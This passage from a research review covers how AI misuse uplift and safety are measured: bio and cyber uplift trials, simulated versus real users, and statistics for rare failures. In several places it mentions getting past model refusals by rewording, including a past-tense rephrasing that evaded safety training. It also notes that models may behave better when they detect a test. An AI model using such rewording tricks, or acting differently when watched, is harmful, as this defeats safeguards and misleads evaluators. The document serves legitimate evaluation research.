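A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, was much smaller but involved real laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet.

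On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI completed all three days of work, compared with one of the other five. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the AI users and three of the others had completed the work. A chemical test then confirmed the protein in samples from three AI users and two of the others. An expert helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups.

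By watching volunteers, the researchers found problems that a success rate would not have revealed. While preparing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers also found the spoken interface distracting and mostly went back to text. These problems seemed to go away with o1, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Such observations could help a developer decide which kinds of advice to restrict.

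Random assignment is designed to deal with differences in aptitude and motivation, provided there are enough people. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that such differences make formal hypothesis testing senseless for uplift studies. But they are right that a trial of ten people should concentrate on how AI helps or misleads its users. A larger trial could both test hypotheses and study how AI affects users' work if observers recorded mistakes at each step, as they recommend.

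### Why the biology results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. On Active Site's cell-growing task, success rose from 55% to 69%, which is 1.25 times the rate but 1.8 times the odds. The corresponding odds ratios are 4.16 for Zhang and colleagues' questions and 4.7 for AISI's written instructions. The gap is smaller than it appears from the headline figures, but still substantial.

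The type of work probably explains much of the remaining difference. A participant can copy a model's answer into a document, but keeping cells alive for weeks requires clean technique and the ability to notice when something looks wrong. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also takes the evidence to suggest that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

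Manual skill can't be the whole explanation, because the models' most damaging mistakes in the Active Site trial were about sequences and materials, which don't involve manual skill. The trial also required a novice to get every part of a long procedure right, while each correct answer in the question sets earned credit. If AI raised the chance of success at each of ten steps from 70% to 80%, the chance of completing all ten would rise from about 3% to 11%. A trial with 76 people per group would probably not detect that increase.

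A better test would have the same people write instructions and then carry them out, so that researchers could see at which step the advantage disappeared. Better models might soon restore an advantage that disappeared when the models gave wrong sequences, but one that disappeared when people handled the cells might take longer to restore.

### RAND's cyber trial

Hacking takes place entirely on a computer, so AI might have the larger effects found on written biology tasks. RAND tested this for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people, from novices to people with technical skills, to work with or without AI on three simulated attacks. Each attack was a chain of challenges, such as finding a weakness and then exploiting it. The models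 included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

AI mostly had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provided little evidence of differences between the groups. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants.

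These figures fit a pattern from other studies, in which AI helps less skilled people most, but the evidence here is weak. Suppose 38% of 40 novices with AI finished, compared with 20% of 40 novices without it. The 95% interval for the 18-point difference would run from about −1 to 37. The difference between AI's effect on novices and its effect on technical participants would be even less certain, because it combines the errors in both estimates.

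Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI seems to have given them enough basic skill or motivation to get started. If that is right, AI might increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than it improves each attempt. A trial that gives everyone the same assignment cannot measure how many people would have started by themselves.

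Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were also 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. Comparing only those who finished loses some of the benefit of random assignment. AI may have helped some slow participants finish when they would otherwise have failed, and including their times would make AI look less helpful than it was.

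In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. RAND's estimate is therefore for AI with its safeguards on, whereas Active Site removed the safety filters. A company needs a trial with safeguards on to decide whether they are good enough, and a trial without them to decide whether it needs any. Testing both versions in a single trial, by adding a third group, would show how much protection the safeguards provide.

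Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of their participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This doesn't necessarily conflict with RAND's result, since many people may get past a refusal by rewording the question once and think no more about it.

### Trials are slower than model releases

RAND published its results in May 2026, a month after a newer model, working alone in a test at AISI, had completed an entire simulated attack on a company. Active Site published its report six months after its last session. Readers might reasonably question how useful these trials are for judging what current models can do.

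The Active Site trial took eight weeks to run and much longer to prepare, and four leading models came out while it was under way. Companies often have only days or weeks between training a model and releasing it. METR, one of whose researchers helped to lead the trial, therefore proposes running trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the faster automated tests that companies run on every model. If novices in a later trial did much better with AI, evaluators could see which automated scores had also risen.

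This seems the best use for such trials, but a single trial provides only one point of comparison. Evaluators will need several trials, with models of different ability, before they can translate a benchmark score into an expected effect on people. METR also accepts that its plan works only if a company can tighten safeguards after release. A company cannot do this reliably with an open-weight model, because it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

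Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had run uplift studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. Several of the problems they raised arise because models change quickly. One practitioner had planned a cyber study around a model that could run code, then noticed the model refusing more requests after an update. In a three-month trial, early and late participants might in effect receive different treatments. Developers could help by guaranteeing researchers access to a fixed version. Active Site instead gave participants new models as they came out, on days 28 and 35. Its result therefore reflects access to the newest models that summer rather than to any particular model.

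People also get better at using AI. One practitioner distinguished between how well people use a model today and how well they might use it some years after its launch. Safety decisions often depend on this later skill, but a trial can measure only current skill. Everyone in the Active Site trial received four hours of training, which may not be enough to show what a practised user could do.

Trials also differ in what the comparison group uses. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial run by Reflection, the company that develops the AI model Beam, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. The comparison group used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already public, rather than the internet alone. The plans written with Beam scored lower than those written with Kimi K3. This result is relevant to whether releasing Beam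 would add to the danger, but it does not show how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

If every developer used the latest rival model as its baseline, risk could rise a lot without any single trial showing a large increase. Ten releases that each raised an attacker's odds of success by 20% would together raise them about sixfold. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. A simple remedy is to keep an internet-only group in every trial alongside the group with the rival model.

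### Novices, incentives and cost

Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to test. Some past attackers had advanced scientific training, and an expert who lacks one piece of knowledge may need much less help than a student who has never grown cells. Experts would also benefit from better models sooner than novices, so a trial of novices may give a late warning. But novices far outnumber experts, and AI could greatly increase the number of potential attackers if it made even a few novices capable of an attack.

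Novices and experts are both worth testing, but METR expects trials with experts to be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure. Experts also vary more than novices do. Researchers could account for this by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order.

Volunteers of any kind may also lack an attacker's motivation. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus at the end, and did not let them study the tasks at home. They attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, but someone determined to build a weapon could work nights for a year. Larger rewards for success would make the trial more realistic but would also tempt people in the internet group to use AI secretly. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is a bigger worry in these trials than in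 drug trials, because chatbots are easier to get than unapproved drugs.

Active Site blocked AI on the devices it supplied, and only four people in the internet group later admitted to using it occasionally. Excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions. Other practitioners recommend an amnesty after the trial, so that participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay.

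Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials without arousing suspicion. But they couldn't ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. That is between the costs METR estimates for two well-known biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Staffing was a bigger constraint than money, because the trial took four people more than a year.

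Detecting smaller effects would be more expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group. At the same cost per person, that would cost almost $8 million, though the actual total would probably be lower because METR reports that most of the costs are fixed. It would be cheaper to choose tasks that more people can finish, after running a larger pilot to estimate the success rate.

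Researchers could also learn more from past trials if more details were published. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, nine had been published, four were under review and three were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One practitioner complained that companies' reports on their models often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Details of a dangerous task may need to stay secret, but the number of participants and the time they had could usually be published safely.

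### Deciding in advance what result would matter

METR's last lesson is that companies should think in advance about which trial results would require safeguards, and develop those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Amazon has tried something similar. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which ones involved AI.

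One group planned with an unreleased AI model from the start, a second planned without it, and a third planned without it, then used it on another day to revise the plan. Amazon had decided beforehand that uplift would count as material only if some measure of quality improved by at least 10% of its scale and the improvement was statistically significant for both new and revised plans.

In the revision test, nobody revised a plan without AI, so an improvement on the second day might come from the extra time. Requiring an improvement in new plans as well guards against such a false alarm. But under both requirements, a model that greatly helped people start a plan and did little to improve an existing one would not count as providing material uplift.

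Only the radiological plans passed both tests, although experts rated some of the model's instructions in each of the four fields as equal to an expert's. Good instructions therefore did not always lead to materially better plans. A company that tested only the model's answers would have reached a more alarming conclusion about the other three fields.

Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had made the difference, updated its content filters and repeated the test. The revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds, but if the second test was small, it could easily have missed a remaining effect.

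## Simulated users compared with real people

Human studies such as Active Site's trial or ARIA's field tests take too much time and money to repeat for every new version of a chatbot. Many testbeds therefore use a second AI model to play the user.

### How a model plays the user

To simulate a user, the tester gives a second model a persona, such as an impatient parent, and a goal, such as finding out whether a child's fever needs a doctor. A program passes messages between this simulated user and the chatbot until the user has an answer or the conversation reaches a set length. An automatic grader then scores the result. In tests of AI agents, for example, the grader may check whether the right flight is now in a booking database.

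*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a simulated user with a goal and instructions that the chatbot never sees. The user model and its settings stay the same for every chatbot tested. To choose that model, five experts rated the realism of six candidates without knowing which was which. Experts can spot an unnatural message this way, but they can't tell whether the chatbot would do as well with a real person.

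Personas let a tester change one thing about the user at a time. In the medical part of *PersonaChatBench* (2026), the clinical facts of a case stay fixed while the simulated patient's trust, patience and willingness to volunteer information vary. If a chatbot misses a diagnosis only when the patient is impatient, the patient's impatience probably contributed to the error.

### The Oxford study of medical advice

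The most thorough comparison with real people concerns medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (preprint April 2025; Nature Medicine, February 2026), reports an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios, named the conditions that might explain them and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

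The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
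|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | More often than people using a model | No significant difference from people using a model |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of people without a chatbot would have.

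The scoring exaggerates the gap between models and people on the first task. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and chatbot users named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that listed five would have had more chances to be right. On the second task, people and models each gave a single answer, and the gap was much smaller.

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, at least half of the people left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

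Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out necessary information, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. In another pair of conversations, two people described a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One got advice from GPT-4o to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers treat this as inconsistency, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have asked the first person about.

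Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for a human study, predicted these results. The models mostly passed on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% where human accuracy was below 20%. The simulated patients did better than real people and varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Where simulated patients' accuracy was 10 percentage points higher, real people's accuracy was only two or three points higher for choosing an action, and no higher for naming a condition. These estimates are rough because there were ten scenarios per model, and a moderate relationship is still possible.

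All the simulated patients also followed the same short prompt, which told the model to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms, but gave it no particular personality. Their failure is good evidence against this common method, but weaker evidence against simulated patients with varied personas.

More medical knowledge alone would not fix the largest loss, which came after the model had given the right answer. Newer chatbots do know more medicine than the old ones tested here, and a better model might also ask about the headache. Tests without people don't settle whether newer models would do better. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that their measured failures depended partly on how the tester posed the question.

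### Customer-service agents with real and simulated customers

For AI agents, the best comparisons use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of an imaginary shop or airline. A simulated customer has instructions, such as to return one item and exchange another, and a program checks whether the database ends in the right state. Researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and leave everything else unchanged.

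In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on 165 tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with models trained specifically to imitate users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the instructions, not to greater realism.

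The automatic grader was a separate source of error. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader marked as failures. They also judged a third of the conversations it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. So even when a person replaces the simulated customer, the benchmark's score doesn't measure how many customers were satisfied.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examines which people simulated customers represent. The study used 18 shop tasks spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, chosen so that the success rate with simulated customers was 50%. The last column below shows the average absolute difference between the real and simulated success rates at each level.

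| Real users | Agent's success rate | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
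| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the dialects remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among older people, although the older African American group had only 22 people. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

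An average can also look right because errors in opposite directions cancel out. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, but only 39% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. The first gap may be partly an artefact of sorting the tasks by just five simulated runs each, since an agent that can complete a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five. The second gap is harder to explain this way, though there were only three tasks at each level of simulated success.

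The choice of simulator also affects an agent's score, so a company could raise the score by switching simulators without changing the agent. The same agent's success rate on the full set of shop tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

Testing with simulated customers may also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. Most of the human failures came from the user, for example through a misunderstanding. The experiment itself may have caused some of these, because a paid participant can forget an assigned request more easily than a customer would forget a real one.

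### Customers who walk away

Simulated users mostly err by being too helpful. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often as people were. Simulated customers also tended to supply their details at once and complain less, which makes the agent's job easier.

Paid participants have agreed to pursue whatever goal they receive, so they can't reveal one kind of error. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen cut off a sample of these conversations at several points, had a model write the customer's next message and compared it with the real one.

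The simulated messages were similar to those of real people who eventually bought. When the simulator imitated people who didn't buy, 13.5% of its messages resisted the sale, compared with 25.1% of the real ones, and the share that weighed up the purchase nearly doubled. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered buying, compared with 45% of real ones. A tester using these simulated customers to see whether an agent could pressure people into buying would overestimate its power, and a developer who trained the agent on them would reward pressure that drives real customers away.

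Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced the average error to a fifth, but mostly by making the simulated buyers too reluctant. Zhou and colleagues also tried a prompt based on their findings, which made some of the simulator's habits more human but made it less like people overall. Realistic behaviour seems to depend on knowing which customers will leave, which a prompt can't supply.

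### What simulated users are good for

Despite these errors, simulated users make possible some tests that can't be run with people. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of a diabetes chatbot in Kenya with up to 55 scenarios and ten personas, including patients who mention an emergency while asking a routine question about diet. The tests produced 2,970 turns of conversation, and repeating them with the same simulated patients after each change to the chatbot takes only computing time. No human study could ask people in a real emergency to try an unproven chatbot, and testers have good reason not to expose volunteers to encouragement of self-harm.

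Simulated users can also give a fair idea of which models people prefer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four models, then had GPT-4o play each of those people. The simulated users ranked the models in the same overall order as the real participants. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a random ranking of four models would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching.

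Simulated users were poor at imitating individuals. They picked the same favourite as the real person 32% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They also ranked the model they saw first as the best in 45% of trials, and the model they saw last in only 7%. This bias did not distort the overall ranking because the researchers had shuffled the order of the models. A tester who always listed the new version first might have found it to be the best regardless of its quality.

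Kirk and colleagues also found that simulated conversations varied much less than human ones, especially when the subject was emotional wellbeing. This is a problem because protecting people from harm is one of the best reasons to use simulated users for that subject.

### Correcting simulations with a human sample

One way to improve simulated users is to base them on real conversations. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people learned mathematics or wrote documents with a chatbot. Giving the simulator a profile of each person's knowledge and writing habits raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. This method cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation. But the researchers drew each profile from the same conversation the simulator had to imitate,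 so the result shows how well a model can re-create a known user, which is easier than predicting a new one.

Another approach accepts that the simulation is wrong and measures by how much. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this statistical calibration. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = simulated rate on all tasks + average of (human result − simulated result) on the tasks that both did

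Suppose simulated users succeed in 75% of 10,000 tasks. On a random 200 of these tasks, simulated users succeed in 74% and people succeed in 60%, a difference of 14 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from 75% gives a corrected rate of 61%. The correction removes the average error as long as the 200 tasks are a random sample and the people resemble the eventual users.

The correction can always be applied, but it saves money only if simulated and human results are correlated. With plenty of simulated data and the best weighting, 200 human results become about as informative as 390 if the correlation is 0.7, but only as informative as 220 if it is 0.3. In the Oxford study, simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no visible relationship with real people's, so the simulated results would have added almost no information to the human ones.

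Running several simulators and checking whether they agree is even cheaper, but the models share many of their mistakes. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models predict survey answers in 12 countries and found that 58% of the variation in their errors was common to all six. Zerhoudi then measured the average error in seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five, which reduced their typical error from 19 to 13 percentage points. The study covered opinion polls rather than conversations, and 13 points would still be a large error in a safety test.

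### Which simulated results to rely on

A dangerous answer to a simulated user is worth acting on, because a person can read the conversation and judge whether a real patient might have written those messages. Telling someone with signs of a brain bleed to lie down is dangerous even if the simulated patient was unusually polite. Safe answers are much weaker evidence that a chatbot is safe, since the simulated patients may have described their symptoms better than real ones would.

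Simulated users are only partly reliable for comparing two versions of a product. An error that affects both versions equally cancels out, which may be why simulated users ranked models better than they imitated people. The error doesn't cancel out if the new version is better mainly with people whom simulators imitate badly. For example, if a chatbot gets better at drawing symptoms out of reticent patients, a test with simulated patients who describe everything at once would show little of that improvement.

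A tester needs real people to estimate a success rate or to support any claim that a product is safe for the public. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area to see whether the conclusions hold. The participants should include older people and speakers of different dialects, and the tester should report each group's results separately.

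## What test results can say about rare and untested failures

A test with a few hundred volunteers is enough to estimate the success rate of a chatbot that succeeds about half the time, but it will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million conversations. Leading AI models answer billions of queries a day, so a failure that rare would still happen thousands of times daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once a model is in public use.

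### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one does not affect the chances in another. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

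When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a document checker that catches all of 300 forged cards probably accepts fewer than 1% of such forgeries. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

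"95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were 3/n or higher, a test of n trials would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. If the test allows one failure, it needs about 4.7 million trials to support the same one-in-a-million claim at 95% confidence.

### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about

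3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

The figure of 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet with half the human death rate would have about a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances needed for fleets that do have accidents.

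| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

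The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For deaths, the hundred cars would need about 500 years.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, and also recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered distances of this order, but in service with passengers. Crash rates can be measured much sooner than death rates because crashes are more common. However, predicting deaths from crashes requires assuming what share of crashes are fatal, and that share may differ between self-driving cars and human drivers because they may crash in different ways.

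Aviation had the same problem earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers flight software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure if they ran the software on one computer, or 114 years if they ran it on 10,000.

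Fixing each bug as it appears does not shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

### When real use differs from the test

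The rule of three also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. Reliability engineers describe use with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of situation a system meets and how often it meets each one. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable*, apply this idea to systems built from several AI agents. The failure rate in the field is a sum over all the situations:

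field failure rate = sum of (share of use × failure rate in that situation)

Suppose that a bank's chatbot reveals something confidential in 0.1% of conversations about individual accounts and in 5% of those about joint accounts. In the test, 90% of conversations concern individual accounts, so the measured rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

Among the bank's customers, only 60% of conversations do, and the rate is

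0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%

The chatbot fails three and a half times as often in use as in the test, although its behaviour in each situation is the same. Testing it on a million more conversations in the 90/10 mix would only make the 0.59% estimate more precise. But if the testers recorded results separately for each kind of account, the bank could work out the rate for its own customers without new tests.

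An untested situation is harder to deal with. Suppose the bank takes over a smaller one, and 2% of conversations now concern accounts in a format the chatbot has never seen. Its failure rate on those could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the other 98% of conversations have the same mix as before, the overall rate is between 2.02% and 4.02%.

More trials with the old accounts can't narrow that range. Even if the chatbot handled those accounts perfectly, the overall failure rate could still be as high as 2%. To claim a rate below one in a million, the bank would have to show that untested situations make up less than a millionth of use, or have another reason to believe the chatbot handles them safely. For a general-purpose chatbot, nobody can list all the situations, let alone estimate how often they occur.

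### When failures are not independent

Running the same test item repeatedly produces less evidence than the number of runs suggests. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read the official hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times each. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs. If those were 90 independent trials, its error rate would be below about 3.3%. But a model that reads a page correctly once will probably do so again, and if there were effectively nine independent trials, one per chemical, the limit would be about 28%. All seven of Gemini-2.5-Flash's failures came from a single chemical, which suggests that the effective number of trials is closer to nine than to 90.

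Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied the same problem for a nuclear power plant's safety system. They found that assuming that tests are independent can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic", because faulty software may run for a long time without failing.

Using one model in many places makes its failures coincide. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small number of models underlie applications in health care, finance and education, and that a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. Suppose that 1,000 banks each have a 0.1% chance of a serious chatbot failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one bank has a failure each day. If all the banks use the same model and fail together, all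 1,000 fail at once, but only every three years or so on average. The average rate is the same, but a three-month pilot would probably miss the shared failure.

Shared weaknesses reduce the benefit of having several models check each other, as they do with the hospital robot's identity checks. Tunctürk and colleagues found that a majority vote protected against the weakest of their three models but did not clearly beat the best one alone. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to flight computers that run several separately written programs, arguing that nobody had good grounds for assuming the programs would fail independently.

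Adversaries are a more serious problem because they choose the situations. A criminal who notices that the bank's chatbot fails more often on joint accounts will ask only about those, raising the failure rate from 2.06% to 5%. The criminal can then try different wordings until one works almost every time, and sell it to others. A wording that ordinary customers would use once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in three million random trials. Bengio and colleagues describe how simply putting a harmful request in the past tense got past models' safety training.

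Three million trials of last month's model without a failure support a claim about this month's model only if there is evidence that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) suggests repeating red teaming periodically, because an update can introduce new weaknesses or undo earlier fixes. Trials without a failure are also poor evidence if the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test.

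### Sampling hard cases and reweighting

Testers can save trials by deliberately oversampling the situations where failures are likely, then correcting for having done so. This is called importance sampling:

estimated field rate = average of [1 for a failure, 0 otherwise] × (share in use / share in test)

Suppose that the chatbot fails only when a couple are divorcing. These conversations make up 0.1% of use, and it fails in 1% of them, so the overall rate is one in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about ten divorces and would probably contain no failures. If the tester makes half the sample divorces, there will be about 50 failures. Each gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, and the estimate is

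50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001

which is the correct rate, with a margin of error of about 28%. Getting as many failures from a random sample would take five million conversations.

The saving depends on knowing the share of divorces. If that share is really 0.5%, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. The saving also depends on failures occurring mainly in conversations about divorce. Each ordinary conversation in this test has a weight of about 2, so one failure among them would multiply the estimate by about 21.

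Researchers have adapted the method to language-model failures that depend on chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a copy of the model to produce the unwanted output much more often. They then weight each output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered copy. For one set of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this approach was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the work of altering the model.

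Those events were simple enough for the researchers to know the true probabilities, and the models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In repeated estimates with GPT-2, the error for the rarest events stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95% of cases, on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to compare two similar products. If the altered model leaves out some of the ways a failure can happen, the estimate can be far too low.

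Other methods have a similar weakness. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a second model by giving more of the sampling budget to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. This works only if signs of the failure are visible early. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods that search for inputs that trigger a rare output often find none for the rarest outputs and then return an estimate of zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

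### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures can still show how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so. A query with a 0.1% probability looks safe after one attempt, but it is more dangerous than one with a probability of one in a billion.

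The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used the ten riskiest queries in a test to estimate how quickly the highest probability rose with the number of queries. The relationship is close to a straight line on a suitable logarithmic scale, and they extended that line to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

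This is a useful way to get more from a small test, but extrapolating to a billion queries is a much bigger step than extrapolating to 90,000. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and assumed that attackers would not adapt. Most of their experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than whether the answer would help anyone. The method therefore addresses scale, but not changes in the mix of queries or determined attackers.

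### Stress tests and safety arguments

A stress test exposes a system to unusually difficult conditions without trying to reproduce how often they occur. The bank could give its chatbot angry customers, missing records and contradictory instructions all at once. Any failure gives the bank something to fix, whatever the failure rate. But to conclude from a pass that the chatbot will also work in ordinary conditions, the bank has to assume that those conditions are easier in every way that matters.

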